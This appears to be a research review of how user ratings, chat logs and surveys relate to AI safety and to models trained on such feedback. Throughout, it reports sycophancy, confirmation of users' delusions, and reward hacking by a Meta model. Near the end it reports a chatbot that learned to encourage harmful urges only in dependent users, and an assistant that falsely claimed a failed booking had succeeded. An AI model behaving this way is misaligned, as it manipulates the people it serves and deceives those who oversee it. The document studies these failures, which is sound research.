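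Public chat logs cover a wider range of people. WildChat collects conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 of the longer WildChat conversations, and found dissatisfaction in 9.1 percent and satisfaction in 3.7 percent. The search covered nine categories of dissatisfaction, including factual errors, ignored instructions, too little detail and an unwelcome style, and none is named for harm.

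Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations by hand and found far more feedback. In their WildChat sample, 30 of 34 users gave feedback in their second message. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, because Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing and requests for more information, such as a label on a chart's axis, as negative feedback. Automatic detection also misses a lot of feedback. A smaller OpenAI model found only 36 percent of the feedback messages in their hand-labelled conversations.

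People don't always agree on what counts as dissatisfaction either. Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well (kappa 0.70), but Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports a kappa of only 0.13 for annotators who judged interaction quality to check the methods of a large study of ChatGPT.

Users in these logs objected to refusals less than leaderboard votes would suggest. Liu and colleagues compared answers that drew complaints, answers that drew praise and random answers, with 1,000 of each from WildChat and 1,000 of each from a second collection, LMSYS. Refusals were about equally common in all three groups, making up about 2.5 percent of the LMSYS answers and under 1 percent of the WildChat ones.

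I would not take this as evidence that users tolerate refusals. Under 1 percent of 1,000 answers is fewer than ten refusals, which is too few for a useful comparison. The method also depends on the user writing another message, and someone who gets a refusal may leave. Arena's voters, by contrast, can see a rival answer beside the refusal.

The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising models for not refusing improper requests. Some users in LMSYS praised the model to coax it into further harmful answers. A developer who trained a model to seek praise would reward it for giving in to these users.

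Researchers disagree about whether complaints can improve answers. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. A reward model given only the original LMSYS request scored the complaint-informed version higher 19 percent of the time. Even when it was also given the complaint, it did so only 48 percent of the time.

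In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the AI judges. The researchers planted mistakes in good answers, such as a reversed cause and effect, and asked two language models to improve the answers with or without a simulated complaint. They repeated the test with real complaints from chat logs. The table shows how often each model fixed the problem.

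| | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted mistakes, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked an AI judge which version was better in the real cases where only the version informed by the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge picked the fixed version in 34 percent of the larger model's cases and 54 percent of the smaller model's.

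The results on planted mistakes are convincing evidence that complaints contain information a model lacks. The results on real complaints are harder to interpret, because a problem counted as "fixed" if an AI judge thought the new answer addressed the complaint. A model that has read the complaint has an obvious advantage on that test, even if its answer is no better. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the judge's verdicts on real complaints (kappa 0.24).

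The bigger difficulty for harmlessness is that a complaint can be clear and useful but wrong to follow. If the landlord writes that the letter is too soft, addressing the complaint means writing worse threats. A language model classified only 47.9 percent of the real complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who makes the same request. The rest were specific to the user, such as a complaint from someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Shi and colleagues faced the same problem when they turned complaints into training data. Some users wanted harmful things, so the researchers added an instruction that the preferred answer should be safe, which replaced the users' judgment with their own.

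### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, worked in the other direction. They looked for potentially harmful conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and then checked whether users liked them. They were interested in three ways an assistant can undermine a user's judgment:

- **Beliefs:** the assistant confirms or encourages a false picture of reality.
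- **Value judgments:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, or who is a good person.
- **Actions:** the user lets the assistant make or script important personal decisions.

A transcript rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One version of Claude screened out conversations that had little relevance, such as technical work, or in which the user showed malicious intent. A stronger version rated the potential for distortion in the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, leaving a minor factual error uncorrected counted as mild, endorsing a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

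More than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" would pass even if the human had chosen "none" or "moderate". The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
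| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

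In some severe cases, Claude told users it was "CONFIRMED" that relatives or government agencies were watching them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote dozens of romantic messages for the user to send word for word. The users had usually asked for this and rarely objected.

These conversations can also hurt other people, such as the partner whom Claude condemned after hearing only one side. But the study measures harm to the user, and the screening would probably have removed a conversation in which a landlord openly wanted to frighten a tenant.

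Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across the whole sample.

| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
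| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Users liked conversations that risked distorting their judgment, but ratings fell well below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its values against their own. However, users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, still rated the conversation favourably.

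The way the researchers identified these cases partly explains the pattern. Signs of distorted actions often included regret, such as a user sending a message Claude wrote and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". Someone who says that will probably press thumbs-down. Signs of distorted beliefs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is praise. The reversal shows that people who notice a bad outcome rate it poorly, but it doesn't show that most people notice bad outcomes.

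Such cases were also very rare. In the December sample, the researchers found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They found no distorted value judgments, so the low ratings for those come only from the sample of rated conversations and may be based on few cases.

The higher ratings for risky conversations don't seem to come from their subject matter, because the same pattern appeared within each subject. But each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users and probably over-report conversations that went very well or very badly.

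The mix of conversations that users rate can also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude became more likely to mislead people or failed less often at ordinary tasks, which would have left fewer complaints about those tasks and a larger share of ratings for personal conversations.

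A single conversation also ends too soon to show some harms. A user might send a message Claude wrote, lose a friend days later and never return to the chat. The researchers therefore treat their counts of actual distortion as minimums. They could not follow users across conversations, which would also be necessary to see dependence develop.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models also favoured distorting answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. This changed the share of distorting answers little. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, favoured distortion less than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably avoid it.

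### The protest over GPT-4o

People can also reject a change to a product. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored the model for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) attributed that decision to feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who wanted more time to move work such as creative ideation off the model. In the same statement, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

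The second protest was loud even though, by OpenAI's figure, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it, according to Small's *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (2026). Some users tried to build their own substitutes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

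The 0.1 percent probably understates how much people wanted GPT-4o, because free users count in the total but could no longer choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. Paying users also had to select it in place of the default model. The petition may instead overstate demand, since signing takes almost no effort.

It is also unclear whether the protesters wanted to keep GPT-4o because it helped them or because they had come to depend on it, since the petition would look the same either way. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update to it in April 2025. Some users regarded GPT-4o as a friend or a spouse, and several lawsuits over deaths named it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning to a product is a sign that it is good for the user, but that inference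 fails if the user returns out of dependence.

Some of the anger was about how OpenAI had behaved. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) complains that OpenAI broke promises about how long GPT-4o would remain available and that about two weeks' notice was too little. Users who had built their work around the model could have objected to this even if they thought its replacement was safer and better.

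### Leaving ChatGPT over a military deal

A clearer case of people leaving on ethical grounds came two weeks later. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it gave the US military unrestricted access to Claude. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon.

On Saturday 28 February, the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026). From then until 3 March, daily deletions averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. Claude overtook ChatGPT in US downloads. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775 percent that Saturday and doubled again on Sunday.

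These percentages don't show how many people left. Suppose one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day. At three times that rate, 12 users in 1,000 would delete it over four days instead of the usual 4, so OpenAI would have lost an extra 0.8 percent of its app users to the protest. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser or reinstall the app later.

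Claude's gains have other possible causes. The dispute gave it days of free publicity, which could have attracted people with no opinion about the Pentagon. *What Users Think of Generative AI* found a sharp rise in reviews of Claude in March and April 2026, but Anthropic also released major features and changed its limits on free use in those months.

Still, this episode shows that users sometimes act on concern for other people, since those who left objected to the deal and not to an answer they had received. They could object because the deal was national news, whereas the landlord's letter to the tenant would stay in a private chat. The one-star reviews lowered the same average score as complaints about bugs, so anyone who saw only the score could not tell that the objection was ethical.

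### Trust among people who stay

A few months later, in June 2026, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of them, Google's Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent. There was no earlier round of the survey, so we can't tell from these shares whether the protest had a lasting effect.

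The order was different for trust. Among 592 people who ranked both assistants, 59 percent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. But only about a third of the sample had used Claude in the past month, and the comparison leaves out people who avoided it because they distrusted it.

Zou argues that people come to trust Claude by using it. Among its users, 76 percent put it in their top three for trust, compared with 41 percent of those who knew of it but didn't use it. The gap could also arise because people who already trusted Claude were more likely to try it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate the two explanations. About 78 percent of ChatGPT's users put it in their top three, but the gap was smaller because 54 percent of non-users did too.

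People can keep using an assistant they disapprove of. In Zou's survey, more than 80 percent of respondents worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also counted how many of five protective tools each person used, such as deleting their history. Knowing the company's training policy was associated with using 0.34 more tools, and each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more.

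Zou concludes that knowledge matters more than concern, but that depends on the units used to measure each. By the same estimates, someone at the top of the concern scale would use about 0.67 more tools than someone at the bottom. The figures still support the view that many people keep using a product without knowing about a practice they might object to.

Leaving is also inconvenient, because an assistant accumulates a user's history, files and preferences. Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, but only 43 percent used different ones as their main choice for different tasks. Some people may therefore reject an assistant for one purpose and keep it for the rest. Someone who stopped asking ChatGPT for personal advice but still used it for recipes would not appear in any count of cancellations.

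## Stated and revealed preferences of the same people

Survey respondents say they value safety, and leaderboard voters mark down refusals, but these are mostly different people judging different things. Even if 80 percent of respondents wanted a cautious assistant and 80 percent of voters rejected refusals, nobody may have contradicted themselves. Researchers can check whether people do by asking them what they want and then having them judge answers to their own requests.

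### A survey followed by conversations

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains both stated preferences and scored chatbot conversations from the same people. The team recruited 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants first used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI language model be factual, creative, helpful and so on. The safety slider was for responses that "are safe and do not risk harm". Participants also wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave.

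The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model that gave the highest-rated answer. Afterwards, participants said how well that answer did on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had influenced their choice.

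The researchers call these ratings "contextual" preferences, to avoid misusing the economists' term "revealed preference". The ratings had a small consequence, since participants had to keep talking to the model they rated highest. But participants had little reason to depend on the model's answers, and their pay didn't change with their ratings.

Participants' survey answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. The link between performance and choice was also unusually weak for safety. Participants who thought the winning answer was very safe did not reliably say they had picked it for that reason.

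### What raised and lowered the ratings

Chen and Zheng used PRISM to test whether people's stated priorities match what they reward. They analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 participants gave to first answers in 7,978 conversations. Safety ranked fourth of the seven qualities they studied, with an average importance of 80.5 out of 100, and helpfulness ranked first, with 89.6.

The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text, such as its length and how many cautionary phrases it contained. They then estimated how each feature related to the rating:

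s_icj = α_c + Σ_k β_k x_cjk + μ_m(j) + π_p(j) + ε_icj

Here *s* is the rating that participant *i* gave answer *j* in conversation *c*. Each *x* is one feature of the answer, and its β is the number of rating points associated with that feature. The formula also includes terms for the model that wrote the answer (μ), the answer's position on the screen (π) and unexplained variation (ε).

The term α_c is a separate baseline for each conversation. Suppose one participant rates four answers 90, 80, 50 and 40, and a stricter participant rates the same answers 60, 50, 20 and 10. The baseline absorbs the 30-point difference between them, so both sets of ratings count as the same evidence. The β values therefore depend only on the differences between one person's ratings of answers to the same request.

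| Feature | Rating points for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Closeness in meaning to the request | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off sentences | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Participants rewarded longer answers most, gave cautionary phrases almost no weight, and marked down refusals, as leaderboard voters do. The median gap between the best and worst answer in a conversation was 52 points. Together, the twelve features, the model and the screen position explained only about a quarter of the variation within conversations.

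The 2.14-point drop is associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a count that combines refusals with disclaimers such as "as an AI", so it does not measure the effect of a single refusal. In their own analysis, Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered ratings more than disclaimers did, so an outright refusal may lower ratings more than the combined figure suggests. The formula also gives each model its own average, which hides part of the penalty if a model refuses often.

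The preference for longer answers, such as 80 words over 40, also might not extend to a choice between 800 words and 400. The PRISM researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words, and the median was 57.

### Cautious wording and perceived safety

The number of cautionary phrases had almost no relationship with how safe participants thought the winning answer was (a standardized association of −0.01). Their choices therefore don't show that people claim to care about safety and then ignore it, since that conclusion assumes that an answer with more of these phrases is safer.

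The measure counts words and phrases such as "risk", "ethical" and "seek professional help", regardless of context. A model that wrote the landlord's threatening letter and added that sending it carried no risk would score higher for caution than one that simply refused to write false threats.

Chen and Zheng therefore also measured safety through other people's eyes. They divided the participants at random into two halves. For each model, they calculated how safe one half had found its winning answers, and used that reputation to analyse the ratings of the other half. They then asked whether people who prioritized safety gave it more weight:

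weight on safety = β + γ × S

*S* measures how important a participant considered safety relative to the other six qualities. It is 1 for someone who placed safety one standard deviation above their own average. A positive γ means that people who say they prioritize safety also reward it more. The table gives the results for safety when the researchers tested three measures together.

| Measure of safety | γ for safety | Standard error |
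|---|---|---|
| Cautionary phrases | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| All twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict perceived safety | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Other people's view of the model's safety | 0.88 | 0.27 |

People who prioritized safety favoured models that others considered safe. The effect is small next to a typical gap of 52 points, but more than three times its standard error. For cautionary phrases, the evidence is too weak to rule out chance, and it was weaker still when the researchers tested them alone (0.20, with a standard error of 0.17). The middle measure is hard to interpret because it barely predicted how safe new participants found an answer, with a correlation of 0.013, the lowest for any of the seven qualities.

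Participants who prioritized safety may also have been more forgiving of refusals. Each additional standard deviation of safety priority reduced the penalty for refusing by an estimated 0.40 points, but this could easily be chance, given how many such pairings the researchers tested. Even if the effect is real, someone with *S* = 1 would still deduct about 1.74 points for a refusal, compared with 2.14 at *S* = 0, so wanting a safe assistant doesn't seem to make people like refusals.

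### Why priorities and ratings might not match

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their judgments with a plausible theory instead of the actual cause. A participant could sincerely believe that safety guides their ratings while responding mostly to length. Some participants may also have overstated how much they care about safety because it sounds respectable.

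But participants did show some insight into their more specific preferences. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The researchers couldn't run the same test for refusals, because their method detected complaints about refusal or evasion from only 3 percent of participants.

Another explanation is that the researchers' measures don't match what people mean by the qualities they say they value. Across all seven qualities, the average γ was 0.00 for measures taken from the text and 0.85 for other people's perceptions. This is good evidence that the size of the gap between stated priorities and ratings depends on how researchers measure the qualities. For safety alone, the difference between 0.32 and 0.88 is too uncertain to show this.

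Other people's perceptions are an imperfect measure too. Participants reported them only for the answers they had rated highest, so an answer that lost because it seemed dangerous never affected its model's reputation for safety. Models with a good reputation for one quality also tended to have one for the others (an average correlation of 0.92), so people who prioritized safety might have been rewarding general quality. When Chen and Zheng removed this shared component, the average γ across the seven qualities fell from 0.93 to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero. They don't give a separate result for safety, which had the least reliable reputations, with only modest agreement between the two halves of the participants about which models were safe (a correlation of 0.35).

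How much safety affects people's choices also depends on the conversation. Someone may care a lot about safety and still ignore it when choosing between four soup recipes. Participants marked safety as irrelevant to their choice in 11 percent of unguided conversations, compared with about 6 percent of the others. They also gave winning answers an average of 85.1 out of 100 for safety, higher than for any other quality. If most of the rival answers seemed equally safe, participants had few chances to choose a safer one. The refusal penalty was also 1.18 points smaller in controversial conversations than in unguided ones.

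The data therefore count against the claim that stated concern for safety is empty, and make it likely that mismatched measures explain part of the gap. They can't show how much poor self-insight contributes to the gap, because nobody independently judged whether each answer was safe. To measure that, researchers would need to show people answers that clearly differ in safety but are otherwise similar, labeled by experts who don't know how participants rated them. Researchers would also need to specify whose safety they are asking about, since the PRISM slider didn't distinguish harm to the user from harm to someone like the tenant.

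A predictive model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the priorities participants had stated on the sliders never detectably improved accuracy, while a better general model raised it by 1.11 percentage points. Participants were rating language models from late 2023, whose short answers and stock disclaimers differ from what people see now, so the size of the refusal penalty in particular may have changed.

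### The same people two years later

In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants. The share who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 percent. The researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

That probably overstates how stable the preferences were, because people tend to agree with their own words. Nearly half of the participants edited their description. The edits changed 121 characters on average, which is a lot for descriptions typically about 40 words long, although the researchers call the edits small.

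Participants then talked to four unlabelled models side by side:

- a small general-purpose model from Meta
- the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version that also adapted to the participant's own ratings from 2023
- a model that received a written profile of the participant.

The researchers compared several ways of finding each participant's favourite model. Participants rated and ranked the models and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription, though the payment was hypothetical. The researchers also recorded which model each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each model.

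Ratings and hypothetical payments identified the same favourite 72 percent of the time. Explicit judgments and behaviour did so only about 30 to 39 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance with four models. Some inconsistency is normal even without a change of method, since participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite 69 percent of the time.

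Kirk and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on self-reports alone. But the behaviour they measured isn't obviously a better guide to what people want. Participants had to talk to all four models, and someone may write more to a model because it keeps misunderstanding them. The study didn't record whether anyone came back to a model later, which would be more informative.

The model adapted to each person's earlier ratings scored 5.8 points higher than the general-purpose one, but most of that gain came from training on everyone's ratings, and individual data added only about 1.5 points. The model given a written profile of each person scored 3.6 points lower than the general-purpose one, largely because it gave shorter answers. Some of these profiles summarized what the person had said they wanted. The profile test used small models and simple instructions, so it doesn't show that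 describing one's preferences to a leading assistant is useless.

Participants also gave more sycophantic models higher ratings. An AI judge scored each model's sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each extra point was associated with 2.25 more rating points, after adjusting for length and other traits. The four models were not designed to differ in safety, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people's ratings have become more or less consistent with their stated concern about harm.

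### Guardrails that some people want and others reject

An average importance of 80.5 also hides disagreement about what a safe assistant should do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the descriptions that all 1,500 PRISM participants wrote before their conversations.

| Subject | People who wanted it | Mixed or unclear | People who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
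| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping people free from danger or threat | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Guardrails on what the AI may say | 106 | 18 | 38 |

Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 65 percent wanted them, 11 percent had mixed views and 23 percent rejected them. Supporters wrote about preventing harm. Opponents wrote about censorship, political correctness and unwelcome truths, but nobody objected to protecting people from danger.

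Some critics objected to over-refusal. One person complained that a model had refused to role-play a conversation about coming out to a transphobic parent, and others said models had wrongly flagged their fiction. Several wanted warnings they could override. One thought an AI should be allowed to produce what they called supposed "hate speech". A developer who saw only that all these people disliked guardrails would not know whether to fix the model's mistakes or change its rules.

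Chen and Zheng's results suggest a similar variety in the ratings. The average penalty for refusal language was 2.14 points, with an estimated standard deviation of 3.43 between people. If the penalties follow a bell curve, about a quarter of participants did not penalize refusals or rewarded them. A second method, which relied on fewer assumptions, was too imprecise to confirm differences of this size.

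Only 21 percent of participants mentioned protection from danger in response to an open question, although the same group rated safety as highly important on a slider. Both results are stated preferences. The slider measures whether people endorse safety when prompted, while the open question measures whether it comes to mind. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that people may leave out what they take for granted, so not mentioning safety doesn't imply indifference to it. Their counts are also approximate, because two people who coded the same descriptions agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49).

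Many participants gave conditional preferences, such as no abusive language unless the user asks for it. Neither a slider nor a choice between two answers can record the condition.

The researchers also checked facts in a random sample of 50 conversations. Of the 12 answers that contained factual claims, nine had at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes, probably without noticing them, even though participants as a whole requested truthfulness more often than anything else.

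### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Social media companies have much more evidence about what people do, because they can adapt to each user's behaviour over months or years. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of evidence with what users said. Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering.

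In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site when it ranked posts by engagement than when it showed them in chronological order. But participants in this study valued the posts chosen by the engagement ranking only slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they valued its political posts less (0.18). The ranking also selected posts that expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Reading them made participants feel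 worse about those opponents.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten posts that each participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the participant's own side, but about as much towards opponents as Twitter's feed did.

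Participants considered each post and said what they wanted, but they were still choosing for themselves. Asking people what they want can reduce the influence of impulse without giving more weight to the interests of the people a post targets.

The simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. People might have chosen polite posts from political opponents if more had been available. The researchers also tried a feed that put less hostile posts first when a participant had valued several posts equally. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side, but the rule against hostility came from the researchers, not from the participants' answers.

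## What models become when trained on each measure

Training can turn a measure's small biases into large changes in behaviour. If cheerful answers get slightly more thumbs-up ratings than plain ones, a developer reading the ratings may not notice, but a model trained on them can become relentlessly cheerful. Training a model on a measure is therefore a way to find out what the measure rewards.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe this effect in an idealized version of training, where each answer's chance of appearing changes according to

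new chance ∝ old chance × exp(β × r)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a model writes the landlord's threatening letter 20 percent of the time and refuses otherwise. A reward model trained on landlords' votes scores the letter 1 point above the refusal, which means about 73 percent of landlords would pick the letter.

| Training pressure (β) | How often the model writes the letter |
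|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 83% |

With enough pressure the model would almost never refuse, although more than a quarter of the landlords preferred the refusal.

Shapira and colleagues use this reasoning to explain sycophancy. Light training makes a model agree with more false beliefs if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than corrections. Heavy training can have the same effect even when corrections earn more on average, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest. They propose a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop it from rising.

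### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on an answer to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained language models on these reactions. Users gave them to only about 0.1 percent of messages, but the researchers preferred them to thumbs-up ratings because Love reactions were more strongly associated with new users still being active in their second week.

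The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had received a Love reaction (a heart). Its average score correlated strongly (0.95) with changes in the live rate of Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. However, it distinguished poorly between accurate and inaccurate answers. It also gave lower scores to some valid refusals, since people rarely give refusals a heart.

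Filtering out such examples with a small safety classifier barely helped, although Movva and colleagues had greatly improved a reward model by reversing Arena votes that had gone against refusals. The Meta team kept most of the data unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward model, trained on annotators' judgments, to correct the bias.

They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 for all three, but the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million live requests.

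| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 answers to 128. The loss of helpfulness was also modest. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer roughly 56 percent of the time. Safety violations rose at the lower weight but no further at the higher one, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so they are weak evidence that more weight on Love steadily makes a model less safe.

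People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The model version trained with the most weight on Love reactions began to add phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when users weren't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model gets a high score without having the quality the score is meant to measure.

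Love reactions mainly measured how warm the tone was and whether the chat was ending. They rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained on users' reactions alone, because every version included the safety reward, which may have prevented worse behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' ratings helped to cause a problem that OpenAI missed in an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

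The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this reward, together with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no test of the update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

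The account is more informative about why the company released the model. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. The trial counted thumbs ratings, among other things, so it favored a model trained to earn a thumbs-up.

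OpenAI said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users went well. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and invite volunteers to try models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with advice that users come to regret, as some Claude users regretted sending messages it had written, but not with flattery whose effects they never discover.

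### Which users a model learns to please

Different users reward different things, and a model may learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, training small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds of training to encourage them.

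The researchers then ran a version in which only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could read a short description of each user, which suggested that the user was either dependent on the chatbot or independent-minded. It learned to encourage the dependent users and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

This makes the harm hard to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the chatbot before and after this training. Adding safety comparisons from Anthropic and Peking University improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when the comparisons made up three-quarters of the training data.

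Having an AI judge remove harmful examples worked better in some settings. In another task, an assistant had to book a trip with a broken tool, and it learned to claim falsely that the booking had succeeded. When the judge filtered the examples, the assistant stopped lying but learned to talk the user out of travelling.

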